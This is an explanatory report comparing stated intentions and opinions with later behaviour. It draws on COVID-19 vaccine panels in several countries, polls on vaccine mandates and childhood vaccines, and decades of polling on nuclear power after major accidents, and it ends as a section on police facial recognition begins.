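Mendolia and Walker used the UK Household Longitudinal Study, a panel that has followed British households since 2009. In November 2020, its interviewers asked people how likely they would be to take a COVID-19 vaccine if anyone who wanted one could have it. By September 2021, when every adult had been offered a dose, 10,073 of those people had also reported whether they had taken one.

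| Answer in November 2020 | People | Had at least one dose by September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 5,992 | 99.7% |
| Likely | 2,608 | 98.7% |
| Unlikely | 925 | 90.8% |
| Very unlikely | 548 | 65.3% |

Almost everyone who said they would take the vaccine did. Of the 1,473 people who had said they were unlikely or very unlikely to take it, about 1,200 (81%) had also received at least one dose ten months later. A government that planned for 15% of adults to refuse would have expected more than four times as many refusals as there were in this panel.

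The early answers were much better at predicting who would refuse. People who had said "very unlikely" were over a hundred times as likely to remain unvaccinated as those who had said "very likely". The 15% of the panel who had expressed doubt accounted for about 85% of the people without a dose in September 2021. With the early and later answers grouped into yes and no, the phi coefficient between them is about 0.36. Its maximum possible value was 0.44, because many more people said no than ended up refusing.

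Mendolia and Walker conclude that health officials can use stated intentions to choose whom to target with information, without waiting to see who gets vaccinated. The people who said they would not get vaccinated and the people who stayed unvaccinated had similar profiles. Both groups were younger and poorer than average, and 31% of the unvaccinated belonged to an ethnic minority, compared with 8% of the vaccinated. But the researchers found almost no differences in pre-pandemic circumstances between the doubters who changed their minds and those who did not.

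About 20% of the people who answered in September 2021 had not answered the question about intentions. When Mendolia and Walker weighted the data to allow for this, their estimates hardly changed. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers have measured, and people who distrust official bodies may be the quickest to stop answering surveys.

### The same test in other countries

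*Can we convince the unvaccinated to vaccinate* reports a similar check on 607 adults from a nationally representative US panel. It compares their intentions in July 2020, before any large trial had published results, with their behaviour in July and August 2021. By then, 52% of those who had called themselves unlikely to take a vaccine had completed the full course, while 14% of those who had called themselves likely to take one had not. Both groups were less likely to get vaccinated than their British counterparts, but the American study counted only full courses, so some of its "unvaccinated" people had probably had one dose.

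In China, Wang, Zhu and colleagues re-interviewed 1,047 adults six months after the national vaccination campaign began. They report that 81.8% of the 936 people who had intended to get vaccinated had done so, compared with 61.3% of the other 111, whom they describe only as "without a prior intention". This second group presumably includes the undecided as well as outright refusers. The abstract also gives the first figure as 834 out of 936, which would be 89%. The percentage is probably right, and 834 looks like the total for both groups, because 81.8% of 936 is 766 and another 68 people in the second group were vaccinated.

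Other panels gave people a middle option between yes and no. In the Polish study *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of people who said they would have the vaccine did so, compared with 56% of the undecided and 22% of those who had said no. Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, found a similar shift towards vaccination among 918 Poles between February and August 2021.

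Kroese et al. (2024) followed 12,512 Dutch adults who were undecided about the vaccine or unwilling to have it when they joined the study. Over the 19 months to June 2022, 86% of the undecided and 34% of the unwilling got it or decided to. Of the roughly 91,000 other participants who had already had it or planned to when they first answered, only 287 later turned against it. The sample was far from representative because three-quarters of the people analysed were women.

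The next table gives the share in each group who later had the vaccine.

| Panel | Said yes | Undecided | Said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 99% | no such answer | 81% |
| United States (full course) | 86% | no such answer | 52% |
| Poland | 96.5% | 56% | 22% |
| Netherlands (vaccinated or intending) | not followed | 86% | 34% |
| China | 82% | 61%, together with "no" | 61%, together with "undecided" |

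People who said they would get vaccinated generally did so in every country, but a stated refusal predicted behavior fairly well only where people could say they were unsure. The British and American questions pushed unsure people to choose a side, which probably explains part of why so many who said no later got vaccinated. Rules and campaigns also differed between the countries, so the wording can't be the full explanation.

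Sabat and colleagues surveyed a panel of 24,952 people in seven countries from April 2020 to January 2022. Their best-known result is that 82% of the willing, 53% of the unwilling and 42% of the hesitant kept their position. These are percentages of answers, though the abstract makes them sound like percentages of people. Among people who were ever hesitant, 42% of answers were hesitant. For example, someone who said "not sure" in two of five answers was hesitant in 40% of them.

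On average, 91% of people who were willing to be vaccinated in one survey gave the same answer in the next, compared with 69% of the unwilling and 44% of the hesitant. In each three-month interval, 38% of the hesitant became willing and 18% became unwilling. Only 10,187 people answered two surveys in a row, so these figures leave out more than half of the sample. Sabat and colleagues also kept asking people about their willingness after they had been vaccinated, which would make willingness look steadier than it was.

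One panel contradicts the others. Yan, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Predictors of COVID-19 actual vaccine uptake in Hong Kong*, telephoned 1,003 adults before the city's campaign and again four to five months into it. People's earlier willingness did not predict whether they had received a dose. The strongest predictor was how many of their family, friends and colleagues had. But only 23.7% of the sample had been vaccinated by the second survey, compared with 70% of eligible residents by the end of November 2021. Many of the willing were perhaps still waiting, since the city had little infection at the time. The analysis also held the vaccination of friends and family constant, which could hide an effect of willingness, because willing people probably tend to have willing friends.

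Sometimes fewer people get vaccinated than intended to. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of the swine flu vaccine, cites earlier research by Harris and colleagues on seasonal flu jabs. They found that only about half of the people who intended to have one did so, while almost everyone who didn't intend to have one went without. A flu jab is easy to put off, and few people will ask whether you've had it. In 2021, by contrast, the COVID-19 vaccine was on the news every night, the British health service was running vaccination centres in sports halls, and people in some countries needed proof of vaccination to eat in restaurants.

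It is risky to apply a correction based on one vaccine to another. A forecaster who lowered the 2020 polls' estimates of COVID-19 vaccination because of experience with flu vaccines would have been further off than one who took the polls at face value.

### What separated the people who switched

Belief that the vaccine worked is the factor that comes up most often. In the Dutch study, each extra point on a five-point scale of belief in the vaccine's protection was associated with a 76% higher rate of switching during the main campaign and a 65% higher rate afterwards. Worry about side effects made no detectable difference, even though much of the public argument was about them. Schmelz and Bowles similarly found that people in Germany who had become more convinced that the vaccine was effective were more likely to move from opposing voluntary vaccination to favouring it.

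Other people also influenced these decisions. Dutch participants who said that most of their friends and family were getting the vaccine switched faster, though belief in the vaccine's efficacy had a stronger effect. In the Hong Kong study, the people around the respondent had the most influence.

Access made a difference even where the vaccine was free. Chinese participants who ran into shortages were less likely to have been vaccinated. Among the American doubters, those with health insurance had more than five times the odds of getting a full course as those without it, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Nobody needed insurance to get the vaccine, but insured people may have been more likely to have a doctor who recommended it, or some uninsured people may have expected a bill.

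The effect of rules is harder to assess. Dutch participants were more likely to switch to getting vaccinated while lockdown measures were strict. Those measures could have persuaded people that the virus was dangerous, or made life without a vaccination certificate inconvenient. All of these panels count people as vaccinated whether they were convinced or just wanted to be allowed into a café, so uptake can overstate how many people approve of the vaccine.

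These findings are associations, and the order of events is sometimes unclear. In the American study, a favourable view of vaccines in general was by far the strongest predictor of switching, and was associated with 29 times the odds. The researchers measured that view in 2021, after most of the switchers had been vaccinated, so vaccination may have led to the favourable view. Schmelz and Bowles likewise acknowledge that people who oppose a vaccine may come to believe it doesn't work because that belief is more comfortable.

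In Germany, age, income and education explained only about 7% of the difference between opponents who had dropped their opposition to voluntary vaccination by May 2021 and those who had not. Adding beliefs and attitudes raised this to 35%. This fits the British result and suggests that early polls would better predict what people did if pollsters asked them why they were refusing.

### May the state require it?

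A person can plan to get vaccinated, and even think everyone has a duty to, while believing the government should not force anyone. Schmelz and Bowles tested how far willingness depends on choice by asking Germans whether they would agree to a vaccine if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and whether they would agree to the same vaccine if the government made it compulsory and checked that people complied.

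The vaccine is the same, so any gap between the answers must come from the compulsion and reflects something close to a moral objection. However, the questions are only about the respondent's own vaccination, not about whether vaccination is a duty or whether a mandate would be fair to others.

In the spring of 2020, 44% of the 2,653 people in the panel fully agreed to enforced vaccination. By the autumn, 28% did, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Two in five of those who had mostly or fully agreed withdrew their support, while 18% of the rest came to support it. About two-thirds were willing to have a voluntary vaccine throughout.

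People who thought a mandate would restrict their freedom were much less willing to have a compulsory vaccine, but no less willing to have a voluntary one. Those who described themselves as more willing to help others were keener on voluntary vaccination but no keener on compulsory vaccination. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that some people see vaccination as something they do for others, and that compulsion takes the moral decision away from them, an effect they call crowding out. If they are right, a mandate can weaken the sense of duty its supporters appeal to.

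The third survey, in May 2021, showed that these opinions were unstable. Among the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys, opposition to enforced vaccination rose from 29% to 43%, then fell to 32%. Opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20% to 18%, then to 12%.

Only 3.3% of respondents opposed voluntary vaccination in every survey, compared with about 17% in an average survey. Consistent opposition to enforced vaccination was higher, at 16.5%, but three-quarters of these respondents had said at least once that they would have the vaccine voluntarily.

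In the United States, the share of people who told the health research organisation KFF that they would "definitely not" have the vaccine stayed between 12% and 16% from December 2020 to January 2022. KFF questioned new people each time, so the figures show only net change, not whether the same people kept refusing. The German panel had a similar level of opposition, but the people opposed were largely different from one survey to the next.

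Some of this movement could be careless answering. Schmelz and Bowles calculated what the observed 17% and 3.3% would imply if no German had changed their mind and a fixed proportion of answers were random. About a third of the answers would have to be random, and the true share of steady opponents would be 5.9%, which is still small. They consider that much random answering unrealistic, partly because people who were willing to be vaccinated answered much more consistently.

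It is unclear whether support for COVID-19 mandates lasted. Early in 2021, majorities of people with an opinion favoured compulsory vaccination in 11 of 14 countries surveyed, according to the first of the two German papers. The German government promised throughout the three surveys that vaccination would stay voluntary, and reversed course only in November 2021, starting with health workers. Schmelz and Bowles thought the reversal had probably hardened opposition, but their last survey was six months earlier. Germany's parliament voted down a general mandate in April 2022, so the panel measured the acceptability of a mandate that most Germans never had to live with.

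### When support falls after decades of use

Every US state has long required children to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine before they enter public school, and the vaccine has been part of routine care since the 1970s. Acceptance was high for decades but has recently fallen.

An earlier crisis of confidence in vaccines began in the United States in April 1955, when children fell ill days after the country licensed its first polio vaccine. Batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government withdrew Cutter's vaccine, paused the whole programme in May and tightened its safety tests. The vaccine was scarce for some weeks, so it is hard to tell how many parents refused it. Demand cannot have suffered for long, because vaccination resumed and polio cases fell from about 29,000 that year to under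 6,000 in 1957. The incident had a clear cause that the authorities could fix, and parents were still frightened of polio.

No comparable failure of the MMR vaccine preceded the recent decline. According to Gallup figures reported by the trade publisher TechTarget, the share of Americans who think it extremely or very important for parents to have their children vaccinated fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024. The share calling it not important at all rose from 1% to 7%.

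Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in support for the school vaccine requirement, which fell from 82% of adults in 2019 to 69% in October 2025. Nearly all of the decline was among Republicans, whose support fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, while support among Democrats held steady.

*One Year In* (2026), a spring 2026 poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77% thought parents should have to vaccinate children for school, including majorities in both parties. This is higher than Pew's figure, probably because Pew asks about the MMR vaccine alone and mentions the risk to other children. The Harvard poll also found that 42% would support a reduced schedule of childhood vaccines.

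| | 2019 | Most recent detailed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination extremely or very important (Gallup) | 84% | 69% (2024) |
| Children should need the MMR vaccine for public school (Pew) | 82% | 69% (2025) |
| Childhood vaccines are "very safe" (Harvard and de Beaumont) | 54% | 57% (2026) |

Americans were no more doubtful about the vaccine's safety in 2026 than in 2019, although the share answering "very safe" reached 70% in 2022 and then dropped back. Their support for the school requirement fell anyway. The gap between the two views is clearest among Republicans. In Pew's survey, 78% of them said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks, but only 52% wanted schools to require it. At least a quarter of Republicans therefore think the vaccine is worth having but would leave the decision to parents. Like the Germans who would take a voluntary vaccine but not a compulsory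 one, they object to the compulsion. Republicans' doubts about the vaccine itself have grown too, since 91% thought the benefits outweighed the risks in 2016.

Republican support fell most sharply between 2019 and 2023, which makes the fight over COVID-19 rules a plausible cause. Guidry and colleagues cite a survey of 23 countries in which 23% of people said the pandemic had made them less willing to have other vaccines. Uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine itself also fell. Although 79% of American adults had completed the first course, only about 20% had the updated booster each autumn from 2022 to 2024. But these surveys can't separate the effect of people's own experience from the effect of what politicians told them, and no poll from the 1970s could have predicted that support for a measles vaccine would come to depend on party.

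Trust in health agencies also depends on who runs them. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, under a new administration, the share of Americans who trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's recommendations fell from 77% to 50%. It fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose slightly among Republicans, from 63% to 67%. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes how federal policy had moved towards recommending fewer vaccines, and over two-thirds of the public thought that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on the agencies' advice. In the German panel, people who trusted public institutions were more willing to be vaccinated, but that link presumably holds only if the institutions recommend the vaccine.

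Behavior has changed in the same direction as opinion. KFF reports falling childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major resurgence of measles. Most parents still vaccinate their children, and KFF (2026) found in October that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines. About half of parents also mistakenly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier for children. President Trump had recently signed an executive order that called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate vaccines.

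One common explanation for the decline is that vaccines have made the diseases they prevent rare. Few parents today have seen a child with measles, so they weigh the small risks of the vaccine against a disease they barely know. If this fully explained the decline, support should recover as measles returns. Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, reports a slight recovery in Gallup's November survey, with over 70% of Americans in favour of childhood vaccination, though this is still below the level of earlier decades. In the same month, however, YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) reported that few Americans were worried about measles affecting their own family.

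## Nuclear power: what accidents did to opinion, and for how long

Nuclear power has had three widely publicized accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and reactor cores melted. Pollsters had asked about nuclear power before each accident and kept asking afterwards, so their figures give some idea of how much each one changed opinion and for how long.

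### Early hopes

When the earliest polls were taken, people knew atomic energy mainly as a bomb. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of American polls, reports that 48% of Americans in 1945 expected industry to be using atomic power every day within ten years. In 1957, 20% thought nuclear power was almost sure to bring great benefits, 56% thought it could help if people learned to use it wisely, and 14% doubted that people would learn to do so. People at the time worried about nuclear war and hardly at all about reactor accidents or waste. In 1964, a few years after the first American nuclear power station opened, 45% expected nuclear power to be a benefit to mankind and 28% a curse.

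These polls measured acceptability, and people were broadly right about what they were asked. Nuclear plants became useful, generating about 18% of American utility-scale electricity in 2024. But pollsters had not asked whether people would want more plants after an accident.

By the mid-1970s utilities were running dozens of reactors, and pollsters usually asked whether to build more. In 1976 the polling firm Harris found 61% of Americans in favour and 22% against. Cambridge Reports, which presented new plants as one of several answers to the energy crisis, found 48% in favour and 31% against that year. Measured support could therefore differ by 13 points between pollsters even without an accident.

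### The American series

*Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (ABC News/Washington Post, 2011) has the longest run of answers to the "build more" question. Harris asked it until 1980, in later years with ABC News, and ABC News and the Washington Post continued it from 1983. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Date | Favour building more plants | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% |
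| 5 April 1979 (a week after Three Mile Island) | 52% | 42% |
| 15 April 1979 | 44% | 43% |
| May 1979 | 52% | 42% |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% |
| 30 April 1986 (four days after Chernobyl) | 28% | 68% |
| 19 May 1986 | 19% | 78% |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% |
| April 2001 | 37% | 59% |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% |
| April 2011 (a month after Fukushima) | 33% | 64% |

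Three Mile Island reduced public support for nuclear power less than its reputation suggests. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* follows the Harris polls month by month. Before the accident, supporters outnumbered opponents by 26 points. The lead shrank to one point within weeks, recovered to 19 by August, and disappeared in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its findings. In January 1980 the lead was 12 points, and opposition was 7 points higher than before the accident. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

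Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports that the share of Americans against a nuclear plant in their area rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident. But Harris had already found 56% against a local plant in October 1978, and the answers had barely changed when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated Harris's question after the accident. Most of the 15-point rise in Gallup's polls must therefore have happened before the accident.

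The biggest fall in the table, from 47% in late 1980 to 27% in early 1983, also came between accidents. A change of pollster may account for some of it. However, *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) plots a Cambridge series that kept the same wording from 1974 to 1990, and labels the early 1980s "military buildup". IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports Rosa's view that opposition grew most in those years, as the United States expanded its nuclear arsenal, and that Chernobyl added little. Rosa's 2001 article gives Chernobyl a larger part, as the event that turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. The table fits the earlier date better, since two-thirds of Americans already opposed new plants in 1985, before Chernobyl, but the timing alone doesn't show that the arms buildup was the reason.

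Meanwhile, utilities had stopped ordering reactors despite majority support for nuclear power. Rosa notes that nobody had ordered one in the United States since 1978, when Harris still found two supporters for every opponent.

After Chernobyl, support for nuclear power fell nine points in three weeks, to 19%. Four years later, when the number of American reactors peaked at 111, support was still near its lowest, at 22%. In San Francisco, by contrast, support for robotaxis rose as they spread through the city. The comparison is loose, because San Franciscans see robotaxis every day and most Americans have never stood near a reactor.

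After Fukushima, support for building more plants was 11 points lower than in 2008, and strong opposition rose from 23% to 47%. In CBS News polls, approval of new plants fell from 57% to 43% (Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, in *Poll*). Both comparisons start from a high point in 2008. On the "build more" question, the answers in April 2011 were almost identical to those of June 2005, when there had been no major accident for nineteen years. Fukushima seems to have reversed a recent gain, and it is unclear how much of that gain would have lasted without the accident.

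### The recovery and its wording

Since 1994, Gallup has asked a milder question, whether people favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support was 57% in 1994 and 62% in 2010, then fell to its lowest point, 44%, in 2016, five years after Fukushima. By March 2025 it was back to 61%, as Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports. If Fukushima caused the fall after 2010, support took about fifteen years to recover.

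Gallup's analysts attribute the 2016 low in support for nuclear power mainly to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power look unnecessary, and suggest that inflation after 2021 contributed to the recovery. Energy prices explain the latest rise less well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power went from an even split to a clear majority.

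Support has also fallen without an accident. In a 1999 Associated Press poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, 45% favoured nuclear energy, down ten points from 1989, although 60% thought the plants had become safer.

The newest polls all show support for nuclear power rising, but they differ on how high it is. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows support for more plants rising from 43% to 59% in five years. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports on a poll from March 2026, and Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) reports on one from May. Bisconti's firm advises on how to win support for nuclear power.

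| What people favour | Pollster and year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear energy as one source of electricity | Bisconti, 2026 | 77% |
| The same | Gallup, 2025 | 61% |
| More nuclear power plants | Pew Research Center, 2025 | 59% |
| More national emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup, 2026 | 46% |
| A nuclear plant in their own area | Gallup, 2026 | 45% |

The questions in the top two rows use nearly the same words, but their results differ by 16 points. Bisconti's survey counts nobody as unsure (77% are in favour and 23% opposed). Its respondents came from a commercial online panel, while Gallup telephones a random sample. The 46% in the fourth row comes from a question with a middle option, "same emphasis as now", which 26% chose.

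Even after seventy years of reactors, many Americans' opinions about nuclear energy are also weak, much like Dutch opinions about carbon capture. In 2025 Bisconti showed respondents a single graph of how much of the time different kinds of power station run at full output. Opposition immediately fell from 28% to 15%. In the 2026 survey, only 14% felt very well informed about nuclear energy.

### Japan after Fukushima

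For thirty years before the Fukushima accident, between 20% and 30% of Japanese people wanted to abolish or reduce nuclear power. *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls* (Kitada, 2013) established this by combining long-running polls from seven organisations with fourteen surveys by Kitada's institute. Four to six months after the accident, the share was 70%.

Public opinion took time to shift that far. *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* (Penney, 2012) compares two polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*.

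| *Asahi* poll | 2007 | April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish nuclear power | 7% | 11% |
| Reduce it | 21% | 30% |
| Keep it as it is | 53% | 51% |
| Increase it | 13% | 5% |

Penney calls the change marginal, which slightly understates it, since the two critical answers together rose from 28% to 41%. In another April poll, by the Japan Research Center and Gallup, opposition had risen from 28% to 47%. Still, about half the country wanted to carry on as before while engineers were struggling to control the plant. By mid-June, nearly three-quarters of voters told *Asahi* they favoured an immediate or gradual phase-out. That autumn, 70% told the broadcaster NHK they wanted to eliminate nuclear power or cut it heavily.

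Part of the later jump comes from wording, because a gradual phase-out is easy to agree to. But Penney also points to the newspapers, magazines and dozens of books that described, in the second half of 2011, how the industry had neglected safety. Risk researchers call this kind of process social amplification. By then, people were judging the operators and regulators as well as the explosions.

Figures in Nuclear Engineering International make the change look far larger, with 64% of people regarding nuclear power as safe before the accident and 14% after it. The magazine's table gives no survey name, date or sample, but it also covers opinion on the future of nuclear power, so readers can see how much the choice of question matters.

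| | Before the accident | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power is safe or reasonably safe | 64% | 14% |
| Nuclear power is dangerous or slightly dangerous | 32% | 78% |
| Promote it | 52% | 32% |
| Keep it at the present level | 30% | 19% |
| Stop it, at once or gradually | 12% | 40% |

The share of people who believed nuclear power was safe fell by 50 points, while the share who wanted to stop it rose by 28. People could answer the safety question out of alarm alone, but on policy they also had to consider where the electricity would come from, and many decided to put up with a danger they now believed in. Kitada found that 60% still called nuclear power "inevitable" after the accident. In a *Yomiuri* newspaper poll that autumn, 57% wanted to keep existing plants running but build no new ones.

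The "before" column is also doubtful. The headings suggest that the pollsters asked for both views after the accident, in which case the 64% depends on respondents' memories. Only 12% in that column wanted to stop nuclear power, whereas *Asahi* had measured 28% for abolition or reduction in 2007, and every year of Kitada's series lies between 20% and 30%. "Reduce" is milder than "stop", so the wording may explain part of the gap. But after a shock, people may well remember trusting nuclear power more than they did.

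Opposition to restarting the reactors that Japan shut down after the accident has since weakened. In February 2023 *Asahi* found 51% in favour of restarts and 42% against, the first majority in favour since the paper began asking in 2013. This is a recovery in support for existing plants only, because people can support restarts and still want an eventual phase-out, as the *Yomiuri* respondents did in 2011.

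### Britain, which hardly reacted

Researchers had expected Fukushima to reduce support for nuclear power in Britain too. Around 2008, several had described British support as reluctant and fragile, arguing that people would tolerate reactors for the sake of the climate until a big accident revived old fears. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*, tested this with three British surveys (1,491 people in 2005, 1,822 in 2010 and 2,050 in August 2011) and two Japanese ones (959 in January 2007 and 1,399 in July 2011).

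Over half of the British respondents would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to tackle climate change, and the accident made no visible difference to that share. In Japan, agreement with the same statement fell from just over 30% to just over 20%. The share of Britons who were very or fairly concerned about nuclear power fell from 54% in 2010 to 47% after Fukushima, and the share who wanted more stations rose from 17% to 23%.

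The improvement may be partly due to a change in survey method. The 2011 survey was the only one that Britons answered online, without an interviewer, and twice as many of them as in 2010 gave no opinion on whether to build more stations. But the change in method is unlikely to have hidden a collapse in support as large as Japan's.

Poortinga and colleagues offer several explanations, none proven. Britain had no recent serious accident of its own, whereas Japan had experienced several, including one at Tokaimura in 1999 that killed two workers. Britons may also have told themselves that a tsunami could not happen in Britain. Similarly, studies after Chernobyl had found that people who blamed the Soviet reactor or its operators kept a better opinion of nuclear power than people who blamed the technology.

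Americans reasoned similarly in 1986, when 55% thought their plants were safer than Soviet ones. In March 2011, only 24% thought American plants had a safer design than Japanese ones, according to the Pew Research Center. But support in the United States fell by roughly as much after Fukushima as after Chernobyl, so it isn't clear that believing domestic plants are safer does much to maintain support for nuclear power.

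The effect of Three Mile Island on opinion abroad had also varied by country. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly at all in Japan and West Germany. In France it may have fallen, although 76% of the French regarded the accident as serious or worse (Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*).

### What people say an accident did to them

After an accident, pollsters often ask people directly whether it changed their minds, and the answers are surprisingly similar. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power. After Fukushima, 42% said they were less confident in its safety, and 38% in a separate poll said they were less likely to support new plants. In Pittsburgh, 37% of respondents to a BikePGH survey gave a similar answer about self-driving cars after the fatal Uber crash.

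The measured changes were much less uniform. Opposition to new plants was 7 points higher nine months after Three Mile Island, and 11 points higher after Fukushima than in 2008. The Pittsburgh cyclists rated the cars slightly better than before.

*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) surveyed the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and again one, six and nineteen months after it. How much people said their views had changed was only weakly related to how much they actually had.

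Panel members were more hostile to nuclear power one month after the accident, but five months later their attitudes had partly recovered. By the end of 1987 they were more hostile than at any earlier point, although there had been no new accident. After Chernobyl they judged a catastrophe at a Dutch plant far more likely, and they kept raising their estimate. Their view of nuclear power's benefits did not change at first, then slowly worsened. Some people seem to have become afraid first and later concluded that nuclear power wasn't much use, much as opponents of a vaccine may come to believe that it doesn't work.

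A poll taken six months after Chernobyl would have wrongly suggested that public opinion was recovering. Dutch election surveys also point to a longer-lasting effect. Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* describes a sharp turn against new plants in 1986 that lasted about a decade.

In Switzerland, the psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist questioned the same 790 people five months before the Fukushima accident and again shortly after it. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, and so did trust in the people running it. But those who had been more trusting before the accident largely remained the more trusting ones, and trust was as closely tied to people's views of risks and benefits as before. People's earlier answers were still a good guide to their later ones. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic,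 2016) also describes a large effect on Swiss attitudes.

People's earlier attitudes seem to have shaped how they interpreted the Three Mile Island accident. Resources for the Future's review describes supporters who were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, and opponents who read the same newspapers and thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Testing this properly would require surveying the same people before and after an accident.

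### Living near a plant

Americans who live near nuclear plants view them more favourably than other Americans do. In a 2022 survey by Bisconti's firm, 86% of these neighbours said they would accept a small modular reactor, a compact new design, at the nearest plant. In 2026, 70% of the general public said they would accept one next to the plant nearest to them.

The neighbours, however, heard the reactors described as "innovative" and as "a new advanced alternative for supplying electricity", while the general public heard only "advanced-design nuclear power plants". Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from the wording.

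The rest could come from experience, since most neighbours have lived beside a reactor for decades without harm, or from money, because a plant brings jobs and local taxes. A selection effect is just as likely. Utilities preferred communities that would accept a plant, and the houses nearby attract engineers and put off people who dread radiation. Bisconti's surveys can't separate these explanations because they cover only current residents. Researchers would have to survey residents before a plant opened, follow them for some years, and compare households that earn a living from it with those that don't.

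Living near a nuclear plant seems to reassure people only while its safety record is good, and may worry them more when they have an accident in mind. In the Japanese General Social Survey, people within 70 kilometres of a plant tended to rate the risk of a disaster higher than people further away. In the week after Three Mile Island, 22% of people in the eastern United States were extremely worried about their own or their family's safety, compared with 12% nationally.

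### Danger, blame, waste and consent

Most opposition to nuclear power seems to be about how the technology performs. After Three Mile Island, the share of Americans opposed to new plants could vary by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety the poll question gave. Only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently and build no more, and some of them may not have had a moral reason.

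Pew asked opponents in 2025 to explain themselves in their own words. Safety came first, at 44%, and 14% mentioned toxic waste.

The Fukushima accident also changed views of nuclear power's danger more than views of its usefulness. Kitada found that anxiety and distrust rose sharply in Japan, while people thought nuclear power was as useful as before and were no more worried about power shortages. Most were unwilling to pay much more for renewable electricity instead.

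One of Poortinga's Japanese results complicates this. The share who agreed that they would support new plants "if we had safer nuclear power stations" fell from 41% in 2007 to 30% in 2011. An accident at an old plant is no reason to reject a safer one, so respondents who took the question literally should have given the same answer both times. Presumably many no longer believed promises of safety. The share who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power also fell, from 19% to 9%.

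That distrust is partly moral. Two Japanese inquiries concluded that Fukushima was a preventable, man-made disaster, and that the operator and regulators had not met basic safety requirements. In late 2011, 87% of people in a *Yomiuri* poll said the government had not informed the public properly. After Three Mile Island, majorities of Americans had likewise accused the plant's owner of concealing the danger. These people objected to how an organisation behaved, as the Pittsburgh cyclists did with Uber, so a more honest operator might answer their complaint where a better reactor would not.

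Nuclear waste raises a different moral question, because it stays dangerous for thousands of years and the people who will have to guard it have no say. Polls are bad at detecting this objection. An opponent who tells Pew "waste" may fear a leak next year or may think it unfair to leave the waste to future generations, and Pew counts both in the same 14%. The long-running poll questions cover building plants, using them and fearing them, so they can't show whether concern for later generations has grown or faded. Rosa wrote in 2001 that worry about waste turned up in virtually every survey that looked into people's reasons, which suggests that it didn't fade in the first few decades.

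Consent of the host community is easier to track. Gallup (2026) reports that 63% of Americans opposed a plant in their area in 2001, 59% in 2007 and 53% in 2026. Local opposition has fallen but is still a majority, although most Americans now favour nuclear power in general. Even among those who want more emphasis on nuclear energy, only 71% would accept a plant nearby, so up to 13% of all adults want more nuclear power but would not accept a plant near them.

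## Police facial recognition: a technology most people never knowingly meet

Police cameras can scan people's faces on the way to the shops without their noticing, whereas people who live beside a nuclear plant know it is there. So even where the police use facial recognition every week, most people judge it from the news or from the wording of the poll they are answering.

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of numbers and scores how similar they are to the numbers for other faces. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), British police use it in three ways. In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or lamppost scan the faces of everybody who walks past and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, while officers wait nearby. In retrospective facial recognition, police use a picture of a suspect, perhaps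 from CCTV, to search a database of over 16.5 million records after an event. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs somebody in the street with a phone to check who they are.

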